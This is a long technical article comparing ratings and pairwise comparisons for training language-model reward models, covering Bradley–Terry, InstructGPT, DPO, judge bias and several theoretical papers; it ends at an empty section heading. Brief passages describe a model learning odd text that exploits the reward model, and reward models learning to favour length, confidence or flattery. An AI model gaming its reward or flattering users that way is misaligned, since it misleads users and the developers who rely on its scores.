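# Comparing instead of scoring: preference-based reward models, scoring bias and language-model reasoning

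## Ratings, comparisons and reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates how highly a judge would rate the answer. Companies that build large language models (systems such as ChatGPT, which generate text a fragment at a time) use reward models to guide training. Nobody knows how to write a formula for "helpful" or "well explained", and no staff of human judges could score every answer a model produces during training. So developers collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores in place of further human judgments.

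The judgments come in two main forms. In a rating, a judge scores one answer on a fixed scale, say 1 to 7. In a comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Nathan Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons, reduced to one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer, and treats ratings as secondary.

The usual argument for comparing answers instead of scoring them is that people use scales differently. One judge may give a 5 to an answer that another would give a 6. Judges don't need a scale to say which of two answers is better. The argument is sound, but it covers only one kind of error. People also tend to favour long answers over short ones and confident answers over hesitant ones, and these biases affect comparisons too.

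### From human judgments to a trained model

Companies rarely describe how they collect feedback, so the clearest public account of the whole procedure is several years old. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a plain text predictor, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

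1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate answers of this kind (about 13,000 prompts).
2. The researchers sampled several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked them, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings.
3. The language model answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

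In the ranking step, a contractor saw between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36, which provides a lot of data for little effort. But comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping all the comparisons for one prompt in the same training update prevented this overfitting.

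The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters. The team removed the last layer, which chooses the next word fragment, and trained the model to output a single number instead. In the reinforcement learning step, they subtracted a penalty from the reward that grows as the language model becomes less like the version produced by the first step. The reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on, so without the penalty the language model could learn to produce strange text that happens to score well. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

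A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which samples n answers to a prompt, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring one. It leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) used this method to study ratings and comparisons side by side because it is simple and had performed robustly in earlier tests against reinforcement learning algorithms.

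### The Bradley–Terry model

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* proposed a way to use comparisons alone to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. A person who compares the same two specimens twice may give different verdicts, and Thurstone used this inconsistency to estimate how far apart the specimens lie on a scale of perceived excellence. A and B are close together if observers pick A 55 percent of the time, and far apart if they pick it 99 percent of the time. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, and Thurstone later described its unit as "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*.

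Today's reward models use a related formula, the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo devised it for chess players in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect about two dozen derivations in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*. It differs from Thurstone's model only in using a logistic curve instead of a normal one, and in practice the two usually fit data almost equally well. Bradley reports in *Paired Comparisons* that statisticians applied such models to food technology, marketing research and sport. Arpad Elo's rating system for chess is closely related. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, and InstructGPT's procedure builds on that work.

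The model gives each item a positive strength π. The probability that A beats B is A's share of the total:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

A neural network naturally outputs numbers of either sign, so reward modellers write the strength as $\pi = e^{r}$, where r is the reward. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

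where σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. If A has reward 6 and B has reward 5, the difference is 1 and A wins with probability 0.73. Adding 100 to both rewards, or subtracting 4 from both, leaves the probability at 0.73. Doubling both rewards, to 12 and 10, keeps A ahead but raises the difference to 2 and the probability to 0.88.

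The formula also makes the strong assumption that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, then A must beat C with odds of 6 to 1. This rules out circles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. Real preferences depend on context and framing and can form such circles. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

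### Two losses, and what comparisons leave out

Training a reward model means adjusting it to make some measure of error, the loss, as small as possible. For ratings the standard choice is the squared error. If the judge gave the answer y to prompt x a score s, the loss is

$$\left(r(x,y) - s\right)^2.$$

For comparisons it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to the judge's actual choice. When the judge chose A,

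$$-\log \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

When the two rewards are equal, this loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 when A is ahead by 1 and to 0.05 when A is ahead by 3. If A is behind by 3, the loss is 3.05, so confident mistakes are penalized most. The formula does not cover ties, and Bansal and colleagues discarded every pair that their judges had called equal before fitting their comparison-based model.

The squared error ties the reward to the rating scale, so a reward model that returned 106 for an answer rated 6 would incur a loss of 10,000. The comparison loss doesn't change if every reward rises by 100, and the added constant may even differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state formally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by some function of the prompt. The practical conclusion in *From Approximation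 to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, is that a comparison-trained reward model has an arbitrary zero level for each prompt.

Comparisons for one prompt therefore can't show whether both answers are bad. Suppose someone asks about a safe dose of a medicine, and one answer is dangerously wrong while the other is slightly less so. A conscientious judge picks the less dangerous one. In the dataset, that pair looks the same as one in which a very good answer beat a good one. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in real data the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that sometimes every answer shown is wrong.

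How much the missing level matters depends on how the reward model is used. Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of answers to one prompt, so adding a constant to all their rewards makes no difference. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a constant doesn't change the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty either. The missing level is a problem when a developer wants to withhold answers that fall below some standard, or to sort answers to many different prompts into good and bad. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero, which supplies one overall reference point but not one for each prompt. Ratings, despite their faults, do include a judgment of level.

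Some developers try to recover some of the lost information by asking how *much* better the winner is. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better", then reduced the replies to a win or loss for training. For Llama 2, Meta added the strength of preference to the loss as a margin. If the chosen answer scores 5 and the rejected one 2, training pushes for a gap greater than 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. A margin describes the gap between two answers but not how good either one is, so it doesn't solve the medicine example. It also makes the rewards depend on how each judge uses the scale. A judge who habitually answers "far better" will pull rewards further apart than a judge who has the same opinions but chooses milder ratings.

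The disappearing constant has one very useful consequence. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model on chosen and rejected answers with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the known solution to the reinforcement learning problem with a drift penalty of strength β. In that solution the trained model's probability for an answer, $\pi^*(y|x)$, equals the starting model's probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, divided by a normalising term $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

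$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible answer. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so subtracting the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's reward cancels it. This leaves the same comparison loss, with each reward replaced by β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when training began, so the language model serves as its own reward model. DPO still relies on the same comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry assumption as the longer procedure, and any bias in the comparisons affects it directly.

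### Scale bias, random noise and content bias

"Bias" in feedback can mean several things, and the case for comparisons depends heavily on which kind is present. *Scale bias* is an error in how a judge uses the scale, such as being lenient, strict or extreme, that leaves the judge's ordering of the answers intact. *Content bias* comes from favouring an irrelevant feature of the answer, such as its length, and can change the ordering. *Random noise* is the variation that Thurstone saw in the same judge's verdicts from day to day.

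Suppose answer A deserves a 6 and answer B deserves a 5 on a 1–7 scale. A lenient rater adds a point to every score, and a strict rater subtracts one.

| | Deserved score | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Answer B | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Now suppose the lenient rater scores only B and the strict rater scores only A. B gets a 6 and A gets a 5, so the worse answer ranks first. If either rater compared the two answers directly, they would choose A. The lenient rater's extra point is added to both scores, so it cancels out of the difference: (6+1) − (5+1) = 1.

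Much of the improvement comes from having the same person judge both answers, whether by scoring or comparing them. If each rater had scored *both* answers, the ratings would also have put A first, 7 to 6 and 5 to 4. Comparison does have an added benefit at the ends of the scale. If A had deserved a 7 and B a 6, the lenient rater would have given both answers 7, the highest score available, and the ratings would have lost a difference that a comparison would have kept.

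Subtracting each rater's average score can also correct ratings for leniency or strictness. Suppose both raters have scored a hundred answers of the same average quality, and the lenient rater's scores average 5 while the strict rater's average 3. B's 6 from the lenient rater becomes +1, A's 5 from the strict rater becomes +2, and A again ranks above B. The correction works when each rater sees enough answers and no rater gets an unusually good or bad batch.

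*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) studies nearly the same situation, in which two conference papers each go to a different reviewer, and explains how such corrections go wrong. When each reviewer gives only one score, there is no average to subtract. Reviewers also differ by more than a constant, so one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 might correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, program chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, who tried to normalise reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". None of these distortions changes a single judge's comparison, as long as that judge still gives better answers higher scores. But Wang and Shah prove that even badly distorted scores can carry information beyond the ranking.

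Random noise behaves differently. Comparison does not remove it, and can even increase it, because a comparison involves two wobbly impressions instead of one. Thurstone worked out by how much. If the impressions of A and B have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation ρ, the impression of the difference has standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}.$$

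If two impressions have equal standard deviations and are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of their difference is about 1.4 times that of a single impression. A positive correlation ρ makes the difference steadier. In Thurstone's example, this happens when a judge in a generous mood sees a little more merit than usual in both specimens. The opposite can happen when one fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse than it would alone, which exaggerates the gap. Thurstone expected this contrast effect to be slight for complex things like handwriting. Ratings of single answers, made in isolation, would avoid it.

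Collecting more judgments reduces the effect of noise. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a single judge chooses the worse answer 27 percent of the time when the true gap is 1, as in the example. A majority vote of five independent judges is wrong about 12 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

Now suppose both raters are biased toward length and B is the longer answer, so each adds 2 points to it. The strict rater's impressions are 5 for A and 6 for B. The lenient rater's are 7 for A and 8 for B, which is outside the scale. Both choose B when asked to compare the answers, and both are wrong. The length bonus applies only to B, so subtraction does not cancel it, and the difference is 6 − (5+2) = −1. Adding judges makes the problem worse, because a majority of 25 judges with this bias will pick the wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time.

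Agreement between judges doesn't protect against tastes they all share. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. That figure reflects noise and differences of opinion, but it doesn't measure the tastes they had in common. Thurstone anticipated this problem in 1927, when he wrote that a group's judgments could be pooled only if the group was not split by "prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen".

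Such tastes are common in the data used to train language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Lambert's book adds that labelers may favor wordy answers or ones that flatter the user's opinions, and may give too much weight to an answer's opening words. The reward model can then spread the problem, because its training data records which answer won but not why. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), if many of the winning answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, a Bradley–Terry reward model may score detail and politeness more highly for all prompts, even those where they are irrelevant. Pairing answers of similar length would reduce a length bias, since both answers would get the extra points and these would cancel, but someone has to suspect the bias first.

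In this example the raters add the same 2 points for length in either format, so length bias affects ratings and comparisons equally. Experiments would have to test whether real judges do the same, or whether seeing two answers side by side makes length or correctness more noticeable.

### Three meanings of "pairwise"

Papers on reward models use "pairwise" to describe the data, the training loss, and a reward model that reads two answers at once. These are separate choices, but claims about one are often repeated as if they applied to the others.

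InstructGPT's reward model was trained on pairwise data with a pairwise loss, but it was a pointwise reward model, meaning it took one answer at a time and returned one number. Most reward models trained on comparisons are built this way. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) sorts training methods into point-wise, pair-wise and list-wise by how many answers enter each training update, not by how many the finished model takes as input.

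A pairwise reward model in the strict sense takes two answers together and returns the better one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, list one called PairJudge RM, which judges solutions to mathematics problems. Its developers trained it to write its verdicts as text, using solutions annotated by another language model, rather than training it with the comparison loss. A pointwise model gives each answer a single score, so if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C. A pairwise model can instead rank C above A. It also needs more computation, since comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 evaluations, while scoring them with a pointwise model takes 16.

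Developers can build pairwise data without asking anyone to compare answers. For mathematics, they can pair a solution that reaches the correct final answer with one that does not. For UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, the pairs come from ratings, with the highest-scoring answer matched to a lower-scoring one. If a single judge gave both scores, that judge's leniency cancels just as it would in a comparison. If different judges gave them, a lenient judge may have scored the worse answer higher than a strict judge scored the better one. The dataset then records a preference for the worse answer, and the comparison loss trains the reward model to reproduce it.

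## What the mathematics says about comparing and scoring

A comparison cancels a lenient rater's extra point, but it also discards the judge's view of how good each answer is. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to prove which format trains a better system. They modelled a judge who rates and a judge who compares, then calculated how quickly a learning algorithm's mistakes shrink as it receives more of each kind of feedback. Comparisons do clearly better in most of the paper, but worse in its last theorem, where the judge has the same bias in both formats.

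### A judge who distorts the scale

Ji and colleagues study an offline contextual bandit, one of the simplest settings for learning to make choices. Applied to a language model, the algorithm sees a prompt, picks one of several complete answers, and earns a reward r, which is how good that answer really is for that prompt. Its choice doesn't affect which prompt comes next. "Offline" means that the algorithm learns from a fixed set of past judgments and can't ask for new ones. It must find a policy, a rule that picks an answer for each prompt, and its error is the average true reward it gives up compared with the best possible policy. The analysis assumes that there are S prompts and A possible answers, and that feedback on one answer reveals nothing about any other. Real reward models do generalise from one text to similar ones, so developers can't use these results to work out how many judgments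 to collect.

Older models of rating add two things to the true reward: a fixed bias for each item and some bell-shaped noise. Ji and colleagues object that a large enough bias would put a bad answer above the best one, and then no amount of data would reveal the mistake. They write the rating as

$$\tilde r = h(r, \varepsilon),$$

where ε is random noise and h is a very general formula for combining it with the true reward. The average rating of an answer with true reward r is $\bar h(r)$. They require $\bar h$ to increase with r, so that better answers get higher ratings on average. The noise must be as likely to push a rating up as down, but it may be larger for some answers than for others, and it may produce extreme ratings more often than a bell curve would. A third, technical condition limits how violently $\bar h$ can stretch or squeeze differences.

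This model leaves out content bias. The only property of an answer that the formula uses is its true reward, so two equally good answers get the same average rating even if one is three times as long. The fixed bias in the older models could have represented a bonus for length. Without it, the theory covers only scale bias and random noise.

In the paper's main example, true rewards run from 0 to 1 and the judge's average rating is the true reward squared. Two answers with true rewards of 0.2 and 0.1 therefore get average ratings of 0.04 and 0.01, so the gap between them falls from 0.1 to 0.03. To tell the answers apart, a developer needs enough ratings to make the random error in each average smaller than the gap. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so the number needed grows as one over the gap squared. If the noise stays the same, the smaller gap requires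 (0.1/0.03)², or about 11 times as many ratings.

The same distortion helps when rewards are high, as when someone is choosing among several good answers. The difference between two squares is $(r_1 - r_2)(r_1 + r_2)$, so squaring shrinks a gap only when the two rewards add up to less than 1. For example, rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 become 0.81 and 0.64, so the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.17 and the developer needs only about a third as many ratings.

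### How fast the errors shrink

For ratings, Ji and colleagues analyse a standard algorithm called LCB, for "lower confidence bound". It averages the ratings of each answer, subtracts a penalty that is larger for answers with few ratings, and picks the answer with the highest result. The penalty is meant to stop it from choosing an answer because of one lucky rating.

Theorem 1 concerns datasets that cover the best answer well and the others hardly at all. Ji and colleagues construct a case in which LCB's average reward falls short of the maximum by a fixed fraction, however large the dataset. With n ratings, their example has n² possible answers, so it isn't a single fixed task on which more data never helps. About half the ratings go to the best answer, and there is a good chance that no other answer gets more than one. Among so many single ratings, one is likely to be extremely high by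 luck. LCB bases its penalty on the variance of the noise, which makes the penalty too small to offset the luckiest rating when extreme ratings are common. An algorithm given the full noise distribution could set a large enough penalty and would eventually find the best policy, but Ji and colleagues think it unrealistic to know this distribution for human raters.

In Theorem 2 the dataset covers every answer equally, and LCB does learn. But Ji and colleagues prove that in the worst case its error is at least a constant times

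$$\bar h^{-1}\!\left(\sqrt{V/n}\right),$$

where V is the variance of the ratings. After n ratings, the averages are uncertain by roughly $\sqrt{V/n}$ on the judge's scale, and $\bar h^{-1}$ converts this back to the scale of true rewards. For the judge who squares rewards, converting back means taking a square root, so an uncertainty of $n^{-1/2}$ becomes an error of $n^{-1/4}$.

Suppose V is 1 and the developer has 10,000 ratings. The averages are uncertain by about 0.01. An answer with a true reward of 0.1 has an average rating of 0.01, so the algorithm can't reliably tell it from a worthless one. With unbiased ratings, it could have detected a difference in true reward of 0.01. To halve the error from 0.1 to 0.05, the developer needs 160,000 ratings, which is 16 times as many, but would need only 4 times as many if the ratings were unbiased.

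Comparisons have the faster rate, by Theorem 4. The judge picks between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula applied to their *true* rewards. The algorithm fits rewards to these choices, then finds the policy that does best under the most pessimistic rewards still compatible with the data. The algorithm's error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, and the dataset only has to cover the answers that the best policy would choose.

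These rates are less decisive than they look. The lower bounds for ratings apply to LCB, and another way of using the same ratings might do better. The $n^{-1/4}$ rate also depends on where the answers' true rewards lie. The curve r² is flat near 0, so small differences vanish there. Around 0.5 its slope is 1, so small differences pass through almost unchanged, and the error should shrink at the ordinary $n^{-1/2}$ rate. Squaring also breaks part of the paper's third condition. In the full version of the example, the noise is proportional to r², so the judge rates poor answers very consistently, which makes them easier to tell apart. The slow rate arises only when answers have true rewards near zero and the noise stays large there.

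The guarantee for comparisons also has a problem, because it contains a constant that grows exponentially with $R\sqrt{SA}$, where R is the largest possible reward, S is the number of prompts and A is the number of possible answers. With 10 prompts, 10 possible answers and rewards between 0 and 1, this factor is about $e^{10}$, or 22,000. The error can't exceed 1, so an error bound of $22{,}000/\sqrt{n}$ is useless until n reaches nearly 500 million. The actual error may be far smaller, but the theorem guarantees only the rate at which it eventually shrinks.

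### The same bias in both formats

Theorem 4 favors comparisons by assuming that a judge who squares every reward when rating stops doing so when comparing. Theorem 5 drops this assumption, so the judge still follows the Bradley–Terry formula but applies it to the distorted rewards $\bar h(r)$. For the answers worth 0.2 and 0.1, the chance of picking the better one falls from 52.5 percent to 50.7 percent, and the number of comparisons needed rises by a factor of about 11, just as the number of ratings did. Shrinking the gap between rewards now hurts both formats equally, and the remaining difference between them is how much noise each judgment contains.

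Ji and colleagues state the result for two answers with perceived rewards between 0 and 1. If $n_{\text{rate}}$ and $n_{\text{pref}}$ are the numbers of ratings and comparisons needed to find the better answer with a given confidence, and σ² measures the variance of the noise in ratings, then

$$\frac{n_{\text{rate}}}{n_{\text{pref}}} < 0.25\,\sigma^2.$$

Ratings therefore need fewer samples whenever σ² is at most 4. At that limit, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, twice the width of the scale.

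The proof has a slip in its constants, and a direct calculation gives a lower break-even point. If the perceived gap g is small, the judge picks the better answer with probability of about ½ + g/4. Each choice has a standard deviation of about ½, so after n comparisons the result lies $g\sqrt n/2$ standard errors away from an even split. With n ratings divided equally between the answers, the gap between the averages is $g\sqrt n/(2\sigma)$ standard errors, where σ is the standard deviation of a rating's random error. The two are equal when σ is 1. The conclusion still holds, because ratings are better unless their random error is as large as the entire scale.

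But it holds partly because the judge who compares is indecisive. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the judge prefers the best possible answer to the worst only 73 percent of the time. Doubling the rewards inside the formula makes the choices more decisive, which favours comparisons by lowering the break-even noise to σ = ½. Ji and colleagues describe the theorem as a case of equally strong bias and uncertainty in both formats, but the theorem allows any amount of noise in ratings, while the formula fixes the noise in comparisons.

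Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons probably work well in practice because people's comparisons contain less bias and noise than their ratings. That may be true, but it is an assumption about people, and testing it requires having people judge the same items in both formats.

### Noise in each judgment

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) had already run such a test. A direct comparison could be more accurate than one derived from scores if people don't compare two things by scoring each one in their heads and subtracting. The paper begins with an argument that assumes they do, and concludes that comparisons can never be better. Anyone who has scores can sort them into an order, so scores contain everything that comparisons do and more. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, no processing of data can add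 information to it.

The team set seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, whom the researchers assigned at random either to give numbers or to compare pairs. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes. These are the revised figures from Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*:

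| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
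| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for them "errors" means how often workers disagreed with each other. Comparing was faster than scoring in all seven tasks and had fewer errors in six. The exception was judging taglines for originality, clarity and relevance, where the two formats had about the same error rate. Of the seven tasks, this one is the most like judging a chatbot's answers.

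Lower noise per judgment may not make comparisons more accurate overall, because each comparison yields only one bit, while a score can be any number from 0 to 100. The researchers calculated how accurately n judgments can recover the values of d items. If each item gets n/d scores with noise of variance $\sigma_c^2$, the average squared error per item is $\sigma_c^2 d/n$. For comparisons that follow Thurstone's model with noise variance $\sigma_o^2$, they proved that the best achievable error is also proportional to $\sigma_o^2 d/n$. Changing the number of items or judgments therefore changes both errors by the same factor, so the choice between formats depends on the noise. This analysis assumes that scores are noisy but unbiased, unlike Ji and colleagues' main results. The practical advice is to collect a few judgments in each format on items with known answers and measure the noise before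 choosing.

Shah and colleagues bound the multiplier for comparisons between 0.0008κ and 5/κ², where κ is at most ¼. Even in the most favourable case, when κ is ¼, comparisons are guaranteed to be better only if the standard deviation of their noise is less than about a ninth of that for scores, and scores are guaranteed to be better only if comparisons are at least 70 times noisier. Most real cases will lie between these limits, where the proof doesn't show which method is better.

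For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues also combined the judgments of five workers at a time. Comparisons recovered the *order* of the items better in all three. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the results were 0.28 for comparisons and 0.13 for scores in spelling, 0.51 and 0.30 for piano notes, and 0.55 and 0.09 for distances. Comparisons also recovered the *values* better for piano notes and distances, but scores did slightly better for spelling. The distance figures may be unreliable, because Shah and colleagues gave an error rate of 46 percent for scored distances in the 2014 paper and changed it to 20 percent in the 2015 paper, yet reported the same combined results in both.

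### What scores keep

Wang and Shah prove that distorted scores carry information beyond the ranking. Their proof starts with two papers and two reviewers, and a coin toss decides which reviewer gets which paper. A reviewer's scores may follow any increasing function of the paper's quality, including one chosen by an adversary. Neither reviewer sees both papers, so a method based on rankings has no ranking to use and can only guess which paper is better.

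Picking the paper with the higher score doesn't reliably beat guessing, because one reviewer may always score above the other. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule is guaranteed to beat it. But a rule with some randomness is. It picks the higher-scoring paper with probability

$$\frac{1 + w}{2}, \qquad w = \frac{\text{gap}}{1 + \text{gap}},$$

so it trusts large gaps more than small ones.

Suppose paper A deserves 0.8 and paper B deserves 0.3. One reviewer is accurate and the other adds 1 to every score. If the generous reviewer gets B, the scores are 0.8 for A and 1.3 for B. The gap is 0.5, and the rule picks A with probability 1/3. If the generous reviewer gets A, the scores are 1.8 for A and 0.3 for B. The gap is 1.5, and the rule picks A with probability 0.8. The two cases are equally likely, so the rule is right about 57 percent of the time. It does better than chance because the gap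 is larger when the generous reviewer has the better paper.

This protection makes the rule less accurate than picking the higher score when both reviewers are perfectly calibrated. In a simulation with random papers, the rule was right a little over 60 percent of the time in that case, while picking the higher score would have been right every time. When one reviewer added a full point, the rule was right about 55 percent of the time and the higher score only 50 percent.

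Wang and Shah extend the idea to many reviewers who each score one of two items. Taking the mean, the median or a pair-by-pair vote can fail to beat guessing, however many reviewers there are, while a majority vote of their randomised rule always beats guessing. They also consider the case where each reviewer scores two papers out of many. Their method keeps every ordering the reviewers gave and uses the scores only where those orderings don't settle which paper is better. If all true rankings are equally likely, it beats every method that uses the orderings alone. They exclude quick paid tasks, where a worker's scores may not match their comparisons. Their theory therefore applies better to careful reviewing than to the Mechanical Turk experiments. Labelling chatbot answers could resemble either, depending on how much time the labellers have.

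Scores can also record how much an improvement matters. Suppose one language model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, a gain worth 100, and a rival improves the wording on two other prompts, each gain worth 0.2. Comparisons record two wins for the rival and one for the first model. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm that is given only which answer won can always select the model its developer would prefer. Training one model on many prompts involves trade-offs of this kind. In one DPO run they tracked, 27 percent of the test prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start, although the overall loss fell.

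The Bradley–Terry formula estimates the size of an improvement from how often judges prefer the improved version. But judges will almost always prefer a text with a spelling mistake corrected to the original, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula treats the two improvements as roughly equal. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, which isn't enough to measure how often judges prefer one version to the other.

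Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. Labelers reported that this took about 6 to 10 percent longer than plain comparisons. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on wins and losses. The first model had an advantage because it was tested on the kind of data it was trained on, but the result does show that the amounts are not just noise. A labeler's constant leniency still cancels out, but some people offer larger hypothetical payments than others. To correct for this, Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's amounts.

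The problem becomes worse when judges disagree. Ji and colleagues model a single judge and leave groups for later work. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with two or more types of user, a developer can't determine from comparisons which answer has the higher average reward without knowing something about who made each comparison. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer A by 3 points and 40 percent prefer B by 5. B has the higher average reward, by 0.2. But under the Bradley–Terry formula a gap of 3 already makes the choice nearly certain, so the minority's stronger preference adds little to B's share, and A wins 57 percent of the pooled comparisons.

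### Whether a reward model needs the Bradley–Terry formula

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that for many purposes a reward model needs even less than the formula's estimate of strength. They begin by asking why the formula works for reward modelling at all. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots by users' votes, 130 models had played more than 1.7 million matches, an average of over 26,000 each. In reward modelling the "players" are single answers, and most of them play once. Ranking N players from random matches takes at least on the order of N log N matches, but a typical dataset has only N/2.

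The explanation is that a reward model doesn't estimate each answer's strength separately. It computes the reward from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so a comparison between two answers also affects the rewards of similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding, a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss will eventually predict preferences accurately. Apart from some logarithmic factors, their error bound shrinks in proportion to

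$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta + d}},$$

where d is the length of the embedding and α and β describe how well behaved the true preferences are. For an embedding of 1,000 numbers with α = 1 and β = 2, the exponent is about −0.004, so a thousand times as much data reduces this factor by less than 3 percent. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but it can't explain why reward models work with the amounts of data that developers have.

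They then ask what a reward model has to get right. For best-of-n selection, it only has to put responses in the correct order, a requirement they call order consistency. In reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the size of a reward also matters because it determines how far the language model will move from its starting point to obtain it. Stretching some rewards more than others therefore changes the result. Whitfill and Slocum's objection applies to this second use, where one model has to trade off many prompts against each other.

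If only the order of the answers matters, a simpler method is to label every winning answer 1 and every losing answer 0, discard the pairings, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from one answer at a time. The classifier's estimate of the log-odds of winning serves as the reward. This is crude because a good answer that lost to an excellent one gets the same 0 as a terrible answer. But when answers are paired at random, good ones win more often, and the classifier can learn from that.

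Sun and colleagues tested both methods in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets of prompts. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used an existing reward model as the annotator and added random errors, more often for closely matched pairs. They used each trained reward model to select the best of 500 answers, then scored the selected answers with the annotator model. Classifiers generally did better, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10 percent of the labels were wrong. The Bradley–Terry models' performance fell more as errors increased. Human error rates may well be above 10 percent. If the InstructGPT contractors disagreed only because of independent mistakes, their 73 percent agreement would mean that each was wrong about 16 percent of the time. However, the simulated errors were all random. Because the same model labeled the training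 data and scored the final answers, any preference it had for long answers would affect both steps, so the experiment can't show how either method handles content bias.

Neither method requires the two answers in a pair to respond to the same prompt. In the experiments, reward models trained on pairs of answers to different prompts did better than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was largest when answers to the same prompt were of similar quality, because most labels on such close pairs are little better than chance. Comparisons across prompts would also supply some of the missing information about level. For example, a judge who prefers a decent poem to a dangerous answer about medicine gives information that comparing two dangerous answers could not. But the annotator in these experiments was a reward model, which already scores every answer to every prompt on a single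 scale. Human annotators would have to compare a poem with medical advice, which they may find much harder than choosing between two poems.

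## Experiments with human judges

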